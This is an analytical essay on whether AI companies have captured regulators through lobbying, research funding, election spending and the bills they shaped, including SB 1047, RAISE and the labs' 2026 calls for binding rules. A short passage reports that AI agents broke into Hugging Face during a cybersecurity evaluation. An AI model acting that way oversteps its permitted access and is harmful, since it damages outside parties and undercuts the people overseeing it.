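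The evidence on inevitability is weaker. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia as saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. He may have heard it from someone else in the industry, or it may have been a common phrase. Belief in AI's potential was also not confined to people selling it. The largest estimate of AI's benefits in Leach's examples, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a public call to pause the training of more powerful models.

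Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She counts ten of sixteen as industry representatives, but also says that 21 people testified, which would make ten slightly less than half. The witnesses included professors, media executives and New Hampshire's secretary of state. Leach can use a transcript to show who spoke and which arguments senators repeated, but to show that testimony changed a senator's mind, she would also need to know what the senator thought beforehand.

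Companies can also influence the agenda with technical work. Yew and Judge apply the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between using technology to avoid a law and acting to change it. They classify encryption, synthetic data and training spread across many devices as ways to avoid the law, since these may take data outside the reach of privacy rules. They classify open model releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques as ways to change it, which can draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

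In their examples from safety evaluation, a company develops tests for dangerous capabilities, tells legislators that the science of testing is still young, and proposes that government help to improve the tests before writing detailed rules. Until the tests improve, the company continues to make most of the decisions. In its 2024 response to California's SB 1047, Anthropic called the immaturity of the field a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that the government should concentrate on developing evaluations, which OpenAI also described as nascent.

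Yew and Judge's analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often this works. They accept that the technologies may protect people as advertised. The companies may also have been right that the science was immature, and a law that requires an unreliable test could give false assurance. A company that cites immature science to oppose every binding duty, including simple ones like reporting accidents, deserves more suspicion than one that objects only to a particular test.

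### Lobbying and the movement of staff

Once there is a draft, lobbyists can ask for specific changes. They meet legislators and their staff, explain what a provision would cost, suggest different wording and bring in trade associations to show that other companies agree. One expert told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus". Other experts said that large companies may have more say in what their trade associations decide, so the apparent consensus can partly reflect those companies' own position.

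Industry is much better represented in AI lobbying than any other group. Wei and colleagues cite a report by Luyi Cheng and Mike Tanglis for the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, and that the total number of lobbyists working on AI had risen by 120% in a year. One expert said that 77% of the AI meetings registered by senior European Commission officials that year were with industry. These figures are good measures of access, but they do not measure what the companies asked for or whether officials agreed to it.

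The movement of staff between government and industry, known as the revolving door, makes lobbying more effective. A former official knows the procedure, still has friends in the office and can judge which arguments will persuade them. An official who hopes for an industry job may also go easier on a future employer, though this is difficult to observe. One expert recalled that the top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer left to become a policy executive at Microsoft, and that Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The second representative is evidence of access, though a company of Microsoft's size might have got one anyway.

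Companies can also help pay for technical staff in government. One interviewee, a current or former congressional staffer, thought that such expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be capture, or it could be the benefit of having staff who understand the technology. To tell which, one would have to examine whether the proposals the office dropped would have worked.

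The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024. Some expected it to grow once agencies had rules to apply, because the people who wrote the rules would then be valuable to the companies that had to follow them.

### Control of information and research

A developer knows what data it used, which tests it ran and what went wrong. It can publish favourable results, withhold the rest and answer official questions slowly. The experts' examples included OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies' silence about their training data. A regulator that sees only selected results may underestimate a risk even if every published figure is accurate.

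*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines information that companies give the government openly. Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and often request them earlier. The study covers 2,664 comments from 40 such consultations on AI by ten agencies, excluding short submissions and near-duplicates. The researchers used a language model to extract citations from the comments and compared commenters, adjusting for comment length.

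In their comments, businesses neither cited their own work unusually often, as the researchers had expected they might, nor cited more evidence overall, as a theory of information capture through technical detail would suggest. The researchers' model estimates that a business comment of typical length contains about 4 citations, compared with 7 from a trade association and between 9 and 10 from a civil society group or a university. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

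Self-citation was common in every kind of organisation, but 38 commenters, 5% of the total, produced 55% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research articles, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as something to study further.

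These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm AI regulators with citations in public comments. Regulators may still depend on companies for information, because a citation count misses internal test results that a company describes without a source and anything it decides not to submit. The business category also covers all kinds of firms, not just frontier developers. Tran and colleagues interpret the low number of citations as clear evidence that businesses advocate for a particular policy, while civil society groups act as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options. That goes too far, since they did not code what each comment recommended, and an advocate for a single policy can cite many papers in its favour.

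Research funding affects the evidence at an earlier stage. University researchers who study large models often need computing power or data that only companies can provide. Companies can support the projects that interest them, so some questions get more study than others. Officials may later consult the resulting papers, or the professors who wrote them, as independent sources.

One expert told Wei and colleagues that a company can find people who already agree with it and give them money, a place on an advisory board or a larger audience. This shifts the range of views that officials hear, even if every researcher is honest and nobody is paid to change their mind. Disclosing funding would help officials notice this, but it would not supply the research that nobody funded. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest independent grants and access to computing for academics.

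### From access to changed outcomes

Research on other American regulation has come closer to measuring industry's effect on the rules. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence was greater when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments.

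This finding is a reasonable baseline for AI, with some caution. Earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage, and the rules in the sample did not concern frontier models. Most of the main AI rules so far are also statutes, where companies lobby elected legislators instead of commenting to an agency, so the finding applies more directly to the rules that agencies will write under those statutes. It also does not establish capture, because businesses may point out real mistakes whose correction benefits everyone.

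Later work suggests that how often an agency refers to a group's comments is a poor measure of that group's influence. Tran and colleagues describe a 2026 study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they do this to protect the rule in court. Counting those references as successes for the commenters would greatly exaggerate industry's power. But an unchanged text can be a success for a company that wanted the draft left alone.

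The choice of cases also matters, because someone who studies only famous lobbying victories will conclude that lobbying usually works. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) avoided this by randomly sampling 98 policy issues from 1998 to 2002. It examined whether business and other groups got what they wanted, and how this varied with their opponents. A similar study of AI would include bills that attracted little attention and lobbying requests that failed.

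For each bill or rule in the sample, researchers could collect every draft and submission, using freedom-of-information requests for any that were unpublished. They would split the text into separate duties and record whether each company wanted a duty strengthened, weakened or kept. Other coders, who had not seen the submissions, would record how each duty changed between drafts.

Suppose a draft law contains 100 duties and companies ask legislators to weaken 40 of them. The final law weakens 20 of those 40 (50%) and 6 of the other 60 (10%). That difference would be much better evidence of influence than a list of meetings, but it could have other explanations. Companies may have concentrated on duties that legislators already doubted, or other groups may have asked for the same changes. Researchers could check the dates of the requests, compare duties on which companies and public-interest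 groups disagreed, and look in officials' notes for the reason behind each change. They would then have to judge whether the weaker duties left the public worse off.

Comparing drafts cannot detect successful agenda-setting, because a proposal that officials abandoned before drafting leaves no text to compare. To detect it, researchers would need early policy memos, calendars, correspondence and interviews with the officials who decided what to leave out.

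## Have companies changed actual AI laws?

AI companies have changed the wording of some laws, and the sponsor of California's SB 1047 said they had changed his bill. They have also failed at much of what they tried, including two attempts in 2025 to stop American states from regulating AI. The second of the three questions in Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is whether policy moved towards the industry's wishes. It is usually the easiest to answer, because one can compare drafts.

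### Altman's licensing agency

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Altman also proposed independent audits, and said he did not want the rules to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead.

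Critics suspected an attempt at capture, with some reason, because a licence is the kind of rule most likely to keep competitors out. But Congress never created the agency, so policy did not change and nobody gained. The proposed exemption is also evidence against a plan to exclude start-ups, although a competitor that passed the capability threshold would still have needed permission. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

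### The EU AI Act

Meanwhile, OpenAI was asking the EU for lighter treatment. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, with the heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as hiring. In 2022 European governments discussed extending those duties to general-purpose systems, because a customer could use them for a high-risk purpose. OpenAI objected in a paper it sent to EU officials that September, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, even if customers might use it in high-risk ways. *Time* magazine obtained the paper and published it in June 2023.

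The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. It gave "foundation models" their own duties, including one to assess and reduce foreseeable risks. OpenAI therefore got the change it wanted, but also new obligations. It is hard to say whether OpenAI caused the change, because Google and Microsoft had made the same argument and lawmakers had a good reason of their own to accept it. The high-risk rules assume a product with a known purpose, and a developer often cannot know what its customers will build. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat within days. Parliament kept the foundation-model duties when it voted three weeks later.

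France, Germany and Italy posed a more serious challenge in November, during the final negotiations, when they circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first. The French start-up Mistral, founded that April, had lobbied for this kind of approach. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of Mistral's advisers and shareholders. The German developer Aleph Alpha made a similar case to Mistral's.

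The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties and fines, the parts the three governments had most opposed, but it narrowed the duties. Parliament's text would have required every developer of a foundation model to assess its risks, whereas the final Act requires this only for models that pose systemic risk. The Act also exempts open-weight models without systemic risk from most of the documentation requirements. Mistral's open models at the time were far below the 10^25-operation threshold for systemic risk, so the company gained from both changes, as did other open-weight developers.

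This is the best European candidate for corrosive capture. Mistral clearly intended to shift policy, and policy moved part of the way towards its position. But the French government wanted a national AI champion for its own reasons and might have resisted the rules without Mistral's lobbying. Many programmers and academics had also asked for the open-source exemption. The public may not have lost much either, since a risk assessment for every small model might have cost more than it was worth. If this was capture, it was weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the remaining rules are better than none.

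In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in it. Some members of the European Parliament felt that Mistral had misled them by presenting itself as Europe's independent alternative. Their complaint was about Mistral's honesty, but negotiators had settled the AI Act's text more than two months before the announcement.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By the summer it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to guard against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors.

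In July Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, and to drop most of the enforcement that would take place before any harm occurred. In August Wiener accepted many of its requests.

| Subject | Before August 2024 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division; a board within an existing agency |
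| False safety statements | Criminal penalties for perjury | Civil penalties only |
| State attorney general | Could seek penalties before any harm | Could seek them only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |

Wiener said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry, though they did not include everything Anthropic had asked for. Few cases of AI lobbying offer such direct evidence that the lobbying led to the changes. The amendments benefited all the covered developers, so they were not a barrier against Anthropic's rivals.

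Whether the public lost is harder to judge. A penalty after the fact deters a company only if it expects to be caught and could pay for the damage, and no company can pay for a large enough catastrophe. But regulators who enforced detailed safety standards in 2024 might have locked in methods that soon became obsolete. Anthropic made this second argument, and could have sincerely believed it while also benefiting from it.

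After the amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also developing frontier models, supported it. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, summarises the veto in *An Examination of California and New York Policy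 on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) as a response to a bill that was too broad and not properly based on risk. This summary omits Newsom's objection that the bill covered too few models.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also leaves out small, specialised models, so model size was probably not his decisive objection. SB 53 differs much more in what it requires of developers, since it has no general duty of care and no shutdown requirement. The veto gave most of the industry what it wanted, and the lobbying probably contributed. But Nancy Pelosi, several other members of Congress and some academics also opposed the earlier bill, and Newsom might have vetoed it even if OpenAI had said nothing.

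### SB 53, RAISE and SB 315

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Cuéllar, who had written about tobacco regulation for the Carpenter and Moss volume, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, and in July Wiener amended SB 53 along those lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the new focus on transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047, and notes that the later bills dropped liability for developers.

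The July version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that met certain federal or European commitments as complying with California's rules. The final law does a small part of this by letting the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

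That endorsement led David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, to write in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was to blame for state laws that hurt start-ups. SB 53 is a poor example of such a strategy, since its heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and a few companies of similar size. The changes to the bill, including the removal of audits, suggest corrosive capture instead. Audits would have given the public a check on the companies' own claims, and no start-up would have had to pay for them. The drafts alone do not show who had the audits removed.

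New York's RAISE Act changed after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the original version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Hochul required amendments that removed this ban and cut the fines, and both changes benefited large developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions another motive for the amendments, concern that companies operating nationally would face a patchwork of state rules.

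That concern could explain why Hochul wanted New York to copy California's definitions. It is a weaker explanation for removing the release ban, because a company can obey a stricter rule in one state without breaking a milder one elsewhere. Yet the amended law also gave New York a new oversight office and a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's, and large developers had no reason to want either. The ban may also have been hard to apply, because it depended on predicting how much harm a model would do. RAISE is a plausible case of corrosive capture, but showing that it is one would require knowing what companies asked the governor's office for and how she answered.

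In contrast, Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the independent audits that California's legislature had removed ten months earlier. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes it as the third part of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set of state laws. Audits could favour large developers if only a few firms could perform them and charged high prices, but the law requires them only of large developers. The law offers little support for a claim of capture in either form.

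The three laws are now so similar that policy groups treat them as one model. The American Enterprise Institute compared them in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks. Large developers can accept this approach because several of them were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. Legislators may have chosen it because it was reasonable, because it could pass, or both.

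### The campaign for federal preemption

Many companies and investors would still prefer a single federal rule. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, although Congress had no federal rules ready to replace them. OpenAI had asked the White House in March to override state laws, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted to limit them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

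Republican leaders tried again in November, hoping to attach the language to the annual defence bill, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt also failed. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition.

If either measure had passed, it would have been a strong candidate for corrosive capture, because it would have removed state rules without replacing them, benefited nearly every AI company, and had heavy support from the industry. The two defeats are good evidence that AI companies could not get their most valuable request through Congress, even with a friendly majority.

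President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states with laws the administration disliked. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested each of the administration's moves since the order. The order may still have influenced RAISE, which Hochul signed about a week later, because a law close to California's was easier to defend. The timing is only suggestive, since her negotiations with the legislature were already under way.

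Preemption returned in a milder form in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would displace state AI laws for three years, but this time federal duties would take their place. Its frontier provisions closely follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the draft would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the job of running a system of independent audits.

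OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework two days before news of the draft, and Altman met congressional leaders the same week. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, sets out this timing and examines the blueprint provision by provision. The dates show that OpenAI was trying to shape the debate, but Obernolte and Trahan can hardly have written their draft in response to a document two days old. They could have consulted the company beforehand, but only their correspondence would show whether they did.

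The capture test is harder to apply to the draft than to the moratorium. Developers would gain a single set of rules and three years without stricter state laws. The public would gain nationwide audits, but states would lose the ability to respond if the federal rules proved too weak. An AI safety group told Roll Call that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Much depends on whether the federal agency would enforce the law and what would happen after the three years.

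Congress has not passed it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive for now after the November elections, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company. Lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised but not how much it spent on each. Nvidia may have spent much of its money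 lobbying on chip exports, and Meta much of its money on social media.

The companies, their executives and their investors also funded two rival networks of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light regulation; one national rule that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
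| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending by the network and its allies to late June 2026 | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |

The donors and the New York figures come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and the totals to June come from Fortune (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports Amodei's donation. It also reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The gift can still free other donors' money for campaigns, so the condition matters less than it seems to.

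Until the summer, the side that wanted more regulation was spending more on the election. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, and his race for Congress became the most expensive fight between the two networks. Sledge counts $21.3 million from both sides, slightly less than the total of Stan's figures. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated a particular opponent but probably did not gain a vote against regulation. The race may still have deterred other legislators from proposing AI laws, an effect that would not show up in the text of a bill.

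An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two still awaiting theirs, and that Public First's candidates had won every primary except Bores's. High win rates mean little if a committee mostly backs favourites. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose strategy the AI committees copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

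In the general election, the AI committees largely avoided close races, which had received only 5% of their direct spending by late October, according to Sledge. The most that Leading the Future's affiliates spent on a competitive seat was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, and that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost.

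Public First's side had some successes. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, though White notes that the other AI committees would hardly count this as a shared victory. But it also spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who lost. Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who support AI and data-centre regulation, won all six of its races. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results for Congress, since voters more often cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

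None of this is capture yet, because an election does not change a rule. The money spent on safe seats may eventually matter more than the money lost in South Carolina. Dozens of members of the next Congress received help from one of the networks, and their votes on preemption will be better evidence of capture than the election results. They will also face voters who want stricter rules for AI, including 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in an October survey cited in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026).

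### Government action against the companies

In June 2026 the federal government, which usually sides with the industry against the states, acted against two leading developers. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the Commerce Department cited national security for its export-control order against Anthropic's two models, and informal negotiations ended both that order and the limits on OpenAI's release within weeks.

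A government that did whatever AI companies wanted would not have done this. But capture can benefit only part of an industry, and an order that takes Anthropic's best models off the market helps the company selling the next-best models. There is no public evidence that a competitor asked for the order, and the pressure on OpenAI makes it less likely that the government meant to help Anthropic's largest rival. The negotiations are more troubling than the order, because a well-connected company may have got better terms than one without connections, and there is no published decision to check.

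Other authorities have acted under their ordinary powers. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over a July cybersecurity evaluation in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

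These cases count against the claim that the companies control their regulators, although a subpoena is only a demand for evidence and no court has ruled yet on California's allegations. They are less relevant to whether companies have weakened new AI laws. The FTC is relying on a general power to police unfair and deceptive practices that long predates frontier models, so a company could lose that case and still get the AI statute it wants.

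The companies also still disagree about regulation. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-run regulator like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want a new expert agency, warn that self-regulation works for stockbrokers only because a government agency and decades of securities law back it up. The companies' disagreement makes it hard for them to capture a rule together, but a single company with access to the president may be able to do it alone.

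### The secret testing framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in the summer of 2026 but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part in a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the framework's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both schemes.

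The Information reported that on 30 October the government refused to release any records, despite an agreement with the group in September. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list, which includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws and privileged internal communications.

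Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the government's tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons could help developers pass them or attackers find what they miss. But the same secrecy hides most of the information needed to detect favouritism. Suppose the government clears one company's model in five days and a rival's in thirty. The second model may have performed worse in testing, or someone in the White House may have favoured the first company. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know which models the framework covers, what standard each had to meet, when each review began and ended, and which companies had helped to write the standard.

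Outsiders therefore cannot complete the capture test, because they cannot answer its second question, whether the framework moved towards what a company wanted. The lack of information is not evidence of favouritism, and the framework may treat every developer alike. The court hearing the lawsuit can inspect the withheld records privately and order the release of parts that do not endanger security. The administration could also publish the coverage criteria, the names of the trusted partners and the dates of each review without revealing any test questions.

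## Were the AI labs' 2026 calls for binding rules a bid for capture?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI asked for federal rules stricter than any state had passed, and critics on the right and the left suspected a bid for regulatory capture. The critics have a point that a slowdown agreed between competitors would protect whoever is ahead, and that Anthropic's draft rules let each developer choose its own evaluator. But the published texts exempt small start-ups and contradict the claim that the rules would replace liability. Congress has enacted none of these proposals, so the dispute is about what they would do and why the companies made them.

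### What the companies proposed

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. Anthropic released its own plan on 10 June (Rozen 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*), along with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that a qualified third party should test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as with aircraft.

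The essay was only an outline. Anthropic (2026) put the detail in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which differs from OpenAI's blueprint on several points.

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^25 operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of the most capable models; no figures |
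| Outside checks | The developer regularly engages at least one qualified evaluator | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release; the developer also hires an annual auditor |
| Power over releases | Several options, including fines, a bar on further releases and limits on models already in use | None; the centre only recommends changes |
| Liability | Compliance gives no immunity | No "blanket safe harbors" |
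| State laws | Congress may displace them only with an equally strong law, and only on the functions it covers | Congress should displace state rules on frontier safety once a federal framework exists |

On 12 September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. His plan has three steps:

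1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

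The idea had been circulating since 28 July, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, Amodei among them, asked the US government to support international tools for slowing development. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape that petition, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He also backed Amodei's essay within a day. By 15 September he was saying OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman*. On 21 September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for US-led international standards, with common measurements and incident reports.

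In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation and added speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei also reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

### The accusation

David Sacks, who left his White House post in March but still chairs the president's council of science advisers, has been accusing Anthropic of capture since 2025 and repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, describes Sacks's objection to any AI agency. Sacks compared such an agency to the DMV, where Americans wait for driving licences, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval.

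Sacks answered the September essay within a day, as Constantin (2026) reported on 13 September in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told the companies to slow down by themselves if they wanted to, and to stop pretending that antitrust law stood in the way "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him calling METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei had named as an example, "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

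The accusation rests on three premises:

1. The leading companies would gain from the rules they propose.
2. Government approval would displace liability, and an antitrust exemption would displace competition.
3. The evaluators are not independent of the companies they would check.

Critics on the left share some of these premises but want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects that Amodei, who is proposing the pace, runs the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

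The antimonopoly version focuses on the agreement between competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime. Someone who accepts this version could support every test in Anthropic's framework and still reject the exemption.

### Would approval replace liability?

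Anthropic's text proposes the opposite of what Sacks alleges. Compliance with a federal regime "should not itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. The framework would also preserve people's right to sue under state statutes and common law. This is much less generous to developers than Ball's proposal, under which certification would block many lawsuits.

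OpenAI's wording leaves more room for safe harbours, because a law without "blanket" ones could still contain partial ones, for example for a developer that passed its audit. The blueprint also says liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms, so OpenAI is not proposing that approval replace liability either.

In the Patriot Post column, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson objects that the September essay does not mention product liability. The omission matters less because Anthropic had dealt with the subject three months earlier. The framework rules out a legal presumption, but a developer could still use a favourable evaluation as evidence in court, and a jury might treat it as a sign that the company had been careful.

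Liability and advance testing can also be combined, though Sacks presents them as alternatives. The EU already imposes duties on developers through the AI Act, and from 9 December it will also apply strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person won't have to prove negligence. Liability alone, like the after-the-fact penalties in the amended SB 1047, is weakest against the largest catastrophes, which worry Amodei most.

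### Which rivals would the rules burden?

Erickson argues that an approval process based on model size would approve Anthropic's models and keep start-ups out. But Anthropic's framework places no duties on a start-up below both financial thresholds, however much computing power it uses. Amodei told his critics in August that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", and the framework's text supports him on this point.

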